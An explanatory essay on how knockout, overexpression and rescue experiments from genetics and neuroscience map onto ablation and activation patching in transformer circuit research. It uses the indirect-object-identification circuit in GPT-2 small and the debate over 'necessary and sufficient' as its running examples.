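# Necessity, sufficiency and rescue as standards of proof for circuit claims in neural networks

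## What are knockout, overexpression and rescue, and what are their counterparts in a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. This claim is causal, and observation alone cannot settle it, because a component may be active every time the behaviour occurs without contributing to it. Researchers therefore delete a component, copy its activity from one run of the network into another, or restore what they removed, and then measure the behaviour again.

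Biologists have worked this way for much longer. To learn what a gene does, a geneticist can remove it, switch it on where it is normally inactive, or return it to an animal that lacks it. Neuroscientists do much the same with groups of neurons. Interpretability researchers borrowed the method and much of its vocabulary. They speak of knocking out a component, and of components that are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Whether these terms imply as much about neural networks as they do in biology depends on the details of the experiments in both fields.

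### Three experiments on one gene

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has a gene called *eyeless*. Geneticists first described a mutation in it in 1915. The gene is named for the mutant flies, which lack some or all of their compound eyes.

A loss-of-function experiment removes or reduces a gene's activity, and a knockout removes it completely. The *eyeless* mutants that laboratories keep are not knockouts. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) point out in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene* that the surviving mutations only weaken the gene. Flies that inherited a complete loss of the gene from both parents died, apparently because it also functions in the nervous system, so they reveal little about eyes. The weaker mutants show that a fly needs *eyeless* to make eyes, but not that *eyeless* is the switch that directs cells to become an eye. Losing a gene that only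 supplies a necessary ingredient could also prevent eyes from forming.

To test whether a gene is a switch, one has to turn it on somewhere else. This is a gain-of-function experiment. Such experiments are often called overexpression, but strictly that means making more of a gene's product than usual, while turning a gene on in the wrong tissue is ectopic expression. Halder and colleagues turned on *eyeless* in the wrong tissues using GAL4, a yeast protein that activates any gene with a particular stretch of DNA in front of it. One line of flies made GAL4 in the larval tissues that become wings, legs and antennae, and another carried a copy of *eyeless* behind that stretch of DNA. Their offspring had both, and at 25°C every one grew eye tissue in the wrong places, including all six legs. One wing carried about 350 facets, where a normal eye has about 800. Under the microscope, the extra eyes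 contained the full set of cell types, including photoreceptors, though nobody knew whether the flies could see with them.

The same paper estimates that more than 2,500 genes take part in building an eye. The wing cells already had all of them, and *eyeless* was sufficient to activate them within a living fly. But when Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm*, drove extra *eyeless* in the tissue that normally becomes the eye, the eyes were pink and undersized.

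The third experiment is rescue. A mutant fly may differ from a normal one in more than the gene of interest, so its missing eyes could have some other cause. If a working copy of *eyeless* brings the eyes back, another cause is much less likely. Yuan and colleagues ran this test on one of the standard mutants, and both the fly's own gene and the corresponding mouse gene, *Pax6*, restored the eyes. The *Pax6* of a blind tubeworm from deep-sea vents did not, and the flies lost most of the head as well. Yet the tubeworm protein matches the fly protein at about 91 per cent of positions in one of its DNA-binding regions and 88 per cent in the other. In cultured cells, the fly protein roughly doubled the activity of the control region of *sine oculis*, a gene further down the eye-building pathway, while the tubeworm protein suppressed it. A rescue experiment can therefore confirm that losing a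 part caused the defect and, when the experimenter tries different substitutes, show which properties of that part the animal depends on.

Geneticists use "necessary" and "sufficient" as shorthand for the results of knockout and overexpression. A gene is necessary for a process if a loss-of-function mutation prevents the process. It is sufficient if a gain-of-function mutation makes the process happen in excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not. *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019) defends this usage. Some biologists object to the words, but the experiments behind them are clear enough. A gene can pass either test and fail the other. For example, when two genes do the same job, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

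### The same experiments on neurons

In neuroscience, experimenters usually manipulate a population of cells, such as the AgRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus. To remove these neurons, researchers engineered mice in which only these cells carry a receptor for diphtheria toxin, then gave the mice the toxin. Adult mice stopped eating. Other groups activated the neurons with light (optogenetics) or a drug that acts only on modified neurons (chemogenetics), and the mice sought out food and ate within minutes, according to the review *Preclinical models for obesity research*. Experimenters can also silence neurons briefly instead of killing them, which has no close parallel in a classical mutant.

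The restoration experiment was indirect. AgRP neurons release GABA, a transmitter that inhibits the cells receiving it. *Hypothalamic GABAergic neurons*, a review, reports that mice that had lost these neurons kept eating if they received bretazenil, a drug that partly activates GABA receptors. Delivering the drug to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay to which the neurons project, was enough. The drug replaced one of the neurons' outputs at one of their targets without restoring the neurons themselves, so the result reveals more about what the animal had lost than a transplant of the same cells would have. Another review, *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance*, states in a heading that these neurons are "necessary and sufficient to initiate the full feeding sequence".

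### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This list starts as a code for the token and its position, and each layer adds something to it.

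Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head brings in information from other positions, and in a language model of this kind only from earlier ones. It computes a set of weights over those positions (the attention pattern) by matching a query from the current position against keys from the others, and a separate calculation determines what it copies from the positions with high weights. An MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the numbers at one position without reference to the rest. If *x* stands for the contents of the stream when they reach a layer with twelve heads, the heads change it to

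*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*),

and the MLP block then adds a term of its own. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. Because contributions simply add up, the output of any component can affect any later one, including components many layers further on. One can draw the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and these possible influences as edges, and a circuit is then a small part of the graph.

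### The running example: Mary and John

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

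The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small's average logit difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56. On a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent, presumably because it counts a success only when the correct name has a higher logit than every other token.

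A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes, do something close to this.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that the name has occurred before and where. Two other classes provide the same information indirectly. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and *induction heads*, active at the second "John", attend to that word. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John) read the signal and pass it to the *name mover heads*, where it reduces their attention to both occurrences of "John". The three name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy what they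 attend to into the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. The seventh class, the *backup name mover heads*, matters mainly when the ordinary name movers are removed.

The evidence for these roles is good for the name movers. In a separate test on a wide range of names, each name mover put the input name among its top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence is thinner for the duplicate token and induction heads, where the paper lists checks that the researchers had no time to make. The account also leaves out the MLP blocks. GPT-2 small still does well on the task if any single MLP block after the first is removed, but it fails if all of them are, so the 26-head circuit depends on MLP blocks that are left running.

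### Ablation and patching

In ablation, the simplest intervention, the experimenter replaces a component's output with an uninformative value and runs the rest of the network as usual. The value can be zero, an average, or the component's output on another input, and the choice affects the result. Wang and colleagues, who call the operation a knockout, used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to produce but keeps the information that the output should be a name.

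In the methods appendix of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call the removal of a head "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment". They were studying in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. When they deleted heads one at a time from small attention-only networks, they found that almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. For most of the reported results, they first ran the intact network and stored every attention pattern, then ran it again without the head but with the stored patterns held in place. This removes the head's effect on what later heads copy but keeps its effect on where they attend, a separation that few mutations could achieve in genetics.

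Activation patching replaces a component's output with a real output from another run. It needs two prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a close match that does not. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where "John" becomes the right answer. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt and saves the activations, runs it on the other while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and compares the outputs. It is common to express the result as a share of the gap between the two unaltered runs:

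(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5, always measured as "Mary" minus "John". If a patch into the corrupted run brings the difference up to 1.4, it has recovered 4.9 of 7, or 70 per cent.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" changes only which name is correct, so patching will pick out the components that track the correct name. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, it will miss components that register only that some name should come next. They prefer the logit difference to other measures because a component that raises both names equally has no effect on it. But they warn that this measure can make a patch look more effective than it is. In the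 example above, a patch that only destroyed the network's preference between the two names would bring the difference to zero and score 50 per cent. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

Patching has two directions. In noising, the experimenter copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and researchers treat this as a test of necessity. In denoising, the experimenter copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, and researchers treat this as a test of sufficiency. This pairing is now routine enough that *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for the models that score answers during training, labels its two patching modes "necessity" and "sufficiency".

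Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B send it the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it, because the other still carries the corrupted signal. If the right signal from either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one has no effect. Noising one component at a time therefore misses components that can replace each other, while denoising one at a time misses components that work jointly.

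Denoising is also harder to interpret for components in later layers. Suppose a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the combination. Patching the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run restores the answer, but the neuron isn't sufficient by itself, because its saved activation already includes the effect of the head. This is one reason to check that several interventions agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit that preserves it, and the same effect on examples not used to find the circuit.

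### Which experiment corresponds to which

| Experiment in biology | Example | Closest counterpart in a network | Example in IOI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, lesion, silencing | Flies with a defective *eyeless*; mice without AgRP neurons | Ablation, or noising | Replace the name movers' outputs with averages | Necessity |
| Ectopic expression, stimulation | Eyes on a fly's wing; feeding when light activates AgRP neurons | Denoising | Copy the S-inhibition heads' outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run | Inducing sufficiency: the component brings on the behaviour, with the rest of the network intact |
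| Rescue | A working *eyeless* in the mutant; bretazenil | Ablate a component, then restore its output or supply a substitute | Ablate a name mover, then supply a simple rule that copies the name | The loss of that component caused the failure |
| No routine equivalent | – | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Ablate every head except the 26 | Stand-alone sufficiency: the circuit produces the behaviour without the rest |

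Rescue in the geneticist's sense starts with a damaged network. Denoising could arguably go in the rescue row, since it restores a missing behaviour, but the network in the corrupted run is undamaged and has only received a different sentence.

Adam Scherlis of the research group Redwood Research described a similar experiment in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. The group replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer networks with idealised rules, and compared the damage with that from ablating the same heads. For a previous token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost to ablation. For an induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65 per cent, and a more elaborate one a further 10. Like the mouse gene in the fly, the substitute rule tests an idea about what the missing part does.

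The last row has no routine counterpart in biology because a gene doesn't work on its own. Anderson and Sternberg remark that no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work as bare DNA in a test tube of water. An experimenter can at least attempt the equivalent with a neural network.

### What is easier in a network

Experiments on neural networks avoid several problems that make biological experiments slow or ambiguous. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) opens with the most obvious advantage, which is that a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network for as many inputs as they like. Recording adds no noise, and the researcher knows the strength of every connection. The researcher can also easily make an exact copy of the network, damage it, and run both versions on the same sentence, whereas a geneticist compares groups of flies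 that differ in small, unmeasured ways. With the usual precautions about software and hardware, a repeated run gives the same numbers.

A network also cannot die during an experiment, as an animal can. Of the roughly 20 GAL4 lines that Halder and colleagues tried, only three produced living adults to examine. GPT-2 small returns a full set of logits no matter how many heads experimenters delete, so they can test every component in turn, although the damaged network may not be in a sensible state. The practical limit is computation. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations, all on small models, because a larger network has more heads to test and each test takes more computation. They estimate that the computation needed for a complete set grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a network ten times the size needs about 21 times as much.

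The most important difference for interpreting results is timing. An *eyeless* mutant has had a faulty gene since it was an egg, and the rest of the fly developed around the fault. In the AgRP experiments, the toxin that stopped adult mice from eating had little effect on feeding when researchers gave it to newborns, whose developing brains could still compensate. Ablating a head changes a trained network for a single run, and the weights stay fixed, so the network can't learn to compensate. Its activity can still change within that run because every later component receives an altered residual stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name movers take over much of the function of the ordinary name movers when those are ablated.

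## Do biologists agree on what "necessary and sufficient" means?

Biologists have disputed the phrase "necessary and sufficient" since at least 1978, when two neurobiologists made it the test for a type of nerve cell called a command neuron. *Fifty years of a command neuron*, by Edwards, Heitler and Krasne, describes the classic example, the giant fibres of the crayfish. When sensory input is strong enough, one of these large cells fires, usually only once, and the crayfish escapes by flipping its tail. Many neurobiologists applied the name "command neuron" to any neuron that evoked some response when an experimenter stimulated it, whatever the neuron did in the animal's ordinary life.

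### A test for command neurons

Kupfermann and Weiss, in *The command neuron concept* (1978), proposed a stricter definition, in which a command neuron is both necessary and sufficient for initiating a given behaviour. The experimenter first records how the neuron fires while a stimulus produces the behaviour. To establish necessity, the experimenter then removes the neuron and shows that the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour. The test of sufficiency is to fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour follows. A neuron would fail this test if it needed an unnatural burst of activity to have its effect, or if it set off only part of the behaviour. Activation patching comes close to meeting the requirement for normal activity, because the activation it copies into a component is one that the component produced on a real input.

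The proposal grew out of disappointing experiments on a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* that the neuron they were studying, with its many connections to other cells, looked like an ideal command neuron. But stimulating it never evoked a behaviour. It could only modify activity that other neurons had already started, yet some researchers were calling its counterparts in related molluscs command neurons.

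The journal printed the article with a set of commentaries, several of them sceptical, judging by their titles. Hoyle's was *Who believes in "command neurons?"* and Chapple's was *Do we need "command" neurons?* Zucker (1978) stated in the subtitle of *Command neurons* that a more precise definition reveals gaps in the evidence. Kupfermann and Weiss remember the discussion as largely about whether so narrow a definition was useful. McCarthy (1977), a commentator from outside biology who worked at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared animals with computer programs in a draft of his contribution and suggested paying less attention to the neuron and more to the behaviour. On this view, some behaviours have a single source, meaning that an event in one small part of the system causes them whenever the rest of the system satisfies certain general conditions, and those conditions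 hold an interesting fraction of the time. McCarthy's definition thus included the state of the rest of the system, a point to which later critics of the phrase kept returning.

The definition turned out to be narrow. The Mauthner cells of fish and amphibians drive a very fast escape reflex, and they seem as good a candidate as the crayfish fibres. But goldfish that have lost these cells can still start a fast escape through other pathways, so the cells fail the necessity test. Kupfermann and Weiss had foreseen that single neurons would often fail. They allowed a group to pass the two tests as a whole, and called such a group a command system. Its members could be "command elements", which produce part of the behaviour when fired alone, or "modulatory elements", which produce none of it alone but alter what the others do.

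### What the phrase asserts in logic

Forty years later, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argued that biologists should stop using the phrase. In formal logic, P is necessary and sufficient for Q when the two are equivalent, meaning that Q holds if and only if P does. They illustrate this with the definition of a square, since a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles.

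No gene is both necessary and sufficient for an organ in the logician's sense. Nature's editorial on the dispute, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), uses the example of *eyeless*, the fly gene whose loss prevents eyes and whose activation in a wing produces them. The gene is necessary for a retina. If it were also sufficient, a retina would develop whenever *eyeless* was present, but a retina needs other genes and factors as well. The claim is still false if it is restricted to places where the gene is active. Halder and colleagues note that *eyeless* is active in the developing nervous system as well as in the eye, and an ordinary fly does not grow eyes throughout its nervous system.

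Biologists also apply the phrase to genes other than *eyeless*. *Dynamic rewiring of the retinal determination network switches its function* lists five core genes of the fly's eye-building network, *eyeless* among them, and describes each as necessary for normal eyes and sufficient to direct the growth of extra ones. These claims are consistent as reports of experiments, because switching on one gene in the network can switch on others, and they build the eye together. The claims would contradict each other if "sufficient" meant that a gene could build an eye alone, because the other four could not then be necessary.

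Yoshihara and Yoshihara worry most about the word "sufficient". In a passage quoted in Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), they grant that activating a single neuron may be enough to trigger an effect, but say it is "not actually sufficient for executing the whole effect itself". They would replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing". For experiments that activate neurons with light, they also suggest "triggers", "promotes" and "initiates". Finally, they advise against relying on any short phrase and recommend spelling out the limits of what each experiment suggests.

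They also argue that the phrase has done damage, mainly by leading researchers into two opposite errors. Some researchers, they say, took the criterion for command neurons literally and so wrongly dismissed cells such as the Mauthner cell. According to Neurocritic's summary of the paper, only three neurons fully meet the criterion, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. In studies that use light to control neurons, researchers instead took the phrase too loosely and overstated their results, so a single change of vocabulary is unlikely to fix both problems.

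Anderson and Sternberg, the geneticist and neuroscientist who defend the usage, reply that the logical argument does not apply. A geneticist who calls a gene necessary and sufficient is summarising two experiments, one that removed the gene's function and one that added to it, whereas a definition of a square lists properties of squares. Anderson and Sternberg draw the possible outcomes as two overlapping circles. One circle holds the genes whose loss blocks a process, and the other holds the genes whose added activity causes it. A gene in the overlap has shown both results, under two different experimental conditions, but this no more defines the gene than being in either circle alone would.

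Anderson and Sternberg acknowledge that the summary implies little. Calling gene *a* sufficient for a process does not mean that the process occurs wherever *a* is active, and calling it necessary does not mean that the process could never occur without it under other conditions. They are happy to report the two results in separate sentences, or to add qualifications where space permits. They seem to have the stronger argument about what the words mean, since a term may have a technical sense in one field and another sense elsewhere. But the two sides hardly differ about the facts. Both want writers to state the experimental conditions, and they disagree mainly about what to print when there is no room to do so.

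### Fuel and accelerator

The dispute is also about what one can conclude from a result. Yoshihara and Yoshihara imagine an experimenter who destroys neurons that control the legs and finds that the animal has stopped fighting. These neurons are necessary for aggression in the geneticist's sense, but the animal may have stopped fighting only because it has become less energetic.

Anderson and Sternberg accept the example and answer it by distinguishing permissive from instructive causes. Fuel is permissive because a car needs it to move but goes no faster with a full tank than with half a tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The gears are also instructive, although they act in steps. Removing any of the three stops the car from running, so distinguishing fuel from the accelerator requires a gain-of-function experiment rather than a loss-of-function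 one.

Researchers have confused necessity with sufficiency in print. Bernard (2020), in *On Fallacies in Neuroscience*, describes a paper in a prominent journal in which experimenters injured brain tissue that either had or lacked a certain gene. More cells died in the tissue without the gene, and the experimenters concluded that the gene's protein protects neurons. That conclusion would make the protein a promising target for treatment, but nobody had tested whether more of it saves any cells.

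The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. Suppose that ablating a component of GPT-2 small ruins its ability to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The component might carry the information about which name to produce, or it might be closer to fuel, doing general work that every prediction depends on. To tell these apart, the experimenter can change the component's output, for instance by replacing it with its output from a sentence where "John" is correct, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If the component's output is the same for both sentences, this replacement will not change the answer, even though ablation does.

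### One group, two results

Anderson and Sternberg make a larger concession about neuroscience. When a geneticist calls a gene necessary and sufficient, both experiments concern the same gene, but neuroscientists usually manipulate a population of neurons. They might activate a group with light to evoke a behaviour, then silence the same group to block the behaviour when it would have occurred naturally. One subset of the group might account for the first result and a different subset for the second. Only experiments on single cells can exclude this, and they are rare outside roundworms and fly larvae. Even for the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in the adult fruit fly, one could argue that activating either cell is enough to start a meal while preventing a meal requires silencing both. Anderson and Sternberg recommend saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as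 a population".

A circuit of many attention heads is also a population, and it is easy to construct a case where the worry is justified. Suppose someone claims that two heads, A and B, form the circuit for the task with Mary and John. Head A marks which words in the sentence are names, and its output is the same on the clean and the corrupted prompt. Head B signals which name to produce. A third head, C, which nobody has noticed, sends the same signal as B. The network answers correctly if A is working and either B or C signals the right name.

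Ablating A and B together destroys the behaviour, and copying both from the clean run into the corrupted run restores it. The pair passes both tests, although neither head is both necessary and sufficient. The damage comes entirely from losing A, because C compensates for the loss of B. The recovery comes entirely from restoring B, because A's output is the same in both runs. Both results would be the same if the claimed circuit also included a head that does nothing.

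This problem can easily arise in real circuits because their members do different jobs, as the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified do. There is no reason to expect that the heads whose loss does the most damage are also the ones that restore the answer. Neuroscientists can seldom test each member of a circuit separately, but experimenters working on a neural network can test each head. Such tests would expose the case of A and B but would not settle every case, because some heads have an effect only in combination, and 26 heads form about 67 million different groups. A paper that used Kupfermann and Weiss's vocabulary to say which heads produce part of the behaviour alone, and which only modify the work of others, would be more informative than one that gave a single verdict on the whole group.

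### Finding a cause and explaining a behaviour

Other critics accept the experiments and the words "necessary" and "sufficient", but deny that the results explain anything. Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017) that "to intervene is not to explain". If a neuroscientist activates some neurons in a cat and the cat chases a mouse, the experiment shows only that activating these neurons is enough *for the neuroscientist* to see a chase. Everything else that a chase requires was already in place, and the neuroscientist may know very little about it. Gomez-Marin would call the neurons only "relatively sufficient". He adds that such results are usually averages over many trials and animals, so they may not be true of each one. Circuit claims about neural networks have the same weakness, since a circuit that accounts for the average logit difference over thousands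 of sentences could still fail to account for many of them.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar, Gomez-Marin and colleagues argue that interventions on neurons test causality, while understanding comes from careful study of what problem the animal's behaviour solves and by what steps. They cite the vision scientist David Marr, who said that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. They also point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can produce several behaviours.

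Their most telling evidence for people who study artificial networks comes from a computer chip. Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running three classic video games, treating the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviours. Engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked, so the answer could be checked, and the interventions failed to explain how it worked. Engineers also have full access to a chip, so poor access to the brain may not be the only reason neuroscience has progressed slowly. Interpretability researchers have the same access to a network, but better access does not by itself turn a list of important parts into an explanation.

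Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency "a critical first step, not a solution", and they concede that astronomers found the laws of planetary motion without adding or deleting a planet. They defend the tests because living things contain many parts whose activity rises and falls together, and most of these are not worth pursuing. Cancer researchers spent decades on changes in cell membranes and the cell's internal skeleton before genetic tests identified the genes that cause tumours. Researchers studying the daily clock spent years on oscillating molecules that merely reflected the clock's output. James Watson said of a famous experiment on viruses that such work shows where to look, even if it may not give the answer.

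That is a good defence of the experiments, but it concedes most of the critics' argument. The same reasoning applies to circuit claims. A list of 26 heads shows where to look. An account of how those heads work together is an attempt at an explanation, so it needs evidence of what each head reads and writes, as well as what happens when it is removed.

### Sufficient under which conditions?

In The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of systems as complex as the brain. Lindsay starts from McCarthy's old point that a structure in the brainstem may be "sufficient" for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Lindsay allows that this objection may be trivial, but argues that it matters within the brain, where chemicals known as neuromodulators can drastically change how a neural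 circuit behaves. An experimenter who activates one region and sees a behaviour seldom knows what state the downstream regions were in, or what would have happened in a different state. A second laboratory with a slightly different set-up may reach the opposite conclusion, and both may be right about their own animals, so Lindsay concludes that claims of sufficiency are always conditional.

Necessity is conditional in the same way. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Researchers had argued in several studies that animals can retrieve memories without it, but the results showed only that it was dispensable under the conditions tested. Anyone who relied on those studies might never have tried activating it, and so might have missed that its activity can be sufficient for retrieval.

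Researchers studying a neural network can specify the conditions of an experiment, including the prompts, the ablation value, and the activity of every component outside the circuit. Others can then rerun the experiment with any one of these changed. Lindsay's objection is therefore a practical reason to report the conditions and vary them.

### Wording and inference

Several of the objections concern only wording. Anyone who reads the experiments understands that no gene is logically equivalent to an eye and that no brain region can make a mouse cry without lungs. Replacing "necessary" with "indispensable" doesn't change the evidence. Circuit researchers can ignore these objections as long as they say which experiment they ran. This is more important for them than for geneticists, because "sufficient" in a network may mean either that the circuit works with everything outside it ablated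 or that it switches the behaviour on in an intact network.

Changing the terminology does not answer the objections about inference. A permissive component can be mistaken for an instructive one, a group can pass one test because of some members and another because of others, and identifying a cause does not by itself provide an explanation. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, adds cases in which even perfectly precise interventions mislead. In one, neuron X inhibits neurons Y and Z, and Z also inhibits Y. Removing X frees both Y and Z from its inhibition, but Z then inhibits Y more strongly. The two effects can cancel, leaving Y's activity unchanged, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that X has no influence on Y.

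Some of Parker's other examples depend on feedback, where Y affects the cells that drive it and an intervention can make the whole circuit oscillate. Such feedback does not occur within a single run of a transformer, because each layer affects only later ones. The case of X, Y and Z needs no feedback, so it could arise among three attention heads in successive layers, with X in the first, Z in the second and Y in the third. Ablating X would then appear to show that Y does not depend on X.

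## What does removing a component prove?

The same component can look essential or useless depending on the value used to ablate it. An ablation can also stop a behaviour just by breaking the whole network.

### What to put in its place

The network's output on input *x* is *f*(*x*), and the component's normal output is *A*(*x*). When the experimenter overwrites the component's output with *a*, the network's output is *f*(*x*; *a*). The common ablation methods differ only in the choice of *a*. In the table, *X* and *X*′ are independent random inputs from the task, E is an average over such inputs, and *L* measures how far the ablated network's predictions are from those of the intact network.

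| Ablation | Value of *a* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[*A*(*X*′)] | What happens if it always adds its average output? |
| Resample | *A*(*X*′) | What happens if its output comes from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual (noising) | *A*(*x*′), where *x*′ is a matched prompt | What happens if it lacks only the information that differs between the prompts? |
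| Optimal | the constant that minimises E[*L*(*f*(*X*; *a*), *f*(*X*))] | How well could the network do with no information about the input from this component? |

Li and Subramani see no reason to expect that zero is a neutral value for a transformer's later layers, which learned to work with the component's term present in the residual stream. Zero looks like the natural choice because it deletes that term from the sum.

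Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may lead the network to treat the input as a different one or may conflict with the rest of the residual stream. For example, an experimenter might resample the S-inhibition heads on the sentence about Mary and John, using values from a sentence that repeats the first name instead of the second. The network would lose the signal to avoid "John" and also gain a false signal to avoid "Mary", so the measured damage would include more than the loss of what the heads contributed.

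Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search covers them. Resampling inserts a random value, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond the optimum to spoofing.

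One study ablated every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object identification task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component comes from setting its output to zero specifically, rather than from losing the information it carried.

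Optimal ablation also ranked the components much as counterfactual ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation). The agreement is useful because counterfactual ablation requires a matched prompt for every input, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to write one. But the smallest damage is the right measure only if the question is how much information about the input a component carries. A component that makes the same contribution to every input will score close to zero, even if the network cannot work without it.

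### One head, two verdicts

Suppose an attention head writes 10.2 into the residual stream on one prompt and 9.8 on another. A later head supplies the correct name and contributes 0.35 times the first head's output to the logit difference.

| First head | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
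| Mean ablation (10) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Resampling (values swapped) | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.50 |

Zero ablation destroys the behaviour, while mean ablation changes the output by no more than 0.07 on either prompt. Both results are correct. The network needs a value near 10 from this head, much as the car in Anderson and Sternberg's comparison needs fuel, but it does not need the head to extract any information from the prompt.

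Real networks contain extreme cases of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined Meta's LLaMA2-7B. For a short sentence, a layer's residual stream held about 40,000 numbers. At most four were enormous, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. Setting those four to zero in one layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their averages left it at 68.94 per cent. The four numbers hardly vary from text to text, so replacing them with their averages barely changes them.

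In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, replacing the activations with zeros raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441, while replacing them with their averages left it at 7.26. In Gemma-3-12B, zeros raised it only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models would break, so an experimenter has to try both values.

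### Damage needs a control

A better replacement value does not solve the problem of general damage. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a small network that learned to repeat words, including invented ones, and ablates its hidden units one at a time. Without unit 49, error rates rose to as much as 80 per cent for both real and invented words, because the network stopped before the end of the word. A test on real words alone could have led to the mistaken conclusion that the unit was specific to real words.

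Removing anything from a network also reduces its capacity. To account for this, experimenters usually run a matched random control, in which they ablate a random set of the same size and count only the damage that the targeted ablation causes beyond that baseline. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), for example, compares an intact model with one missing selected parameters and one missing random parameters.

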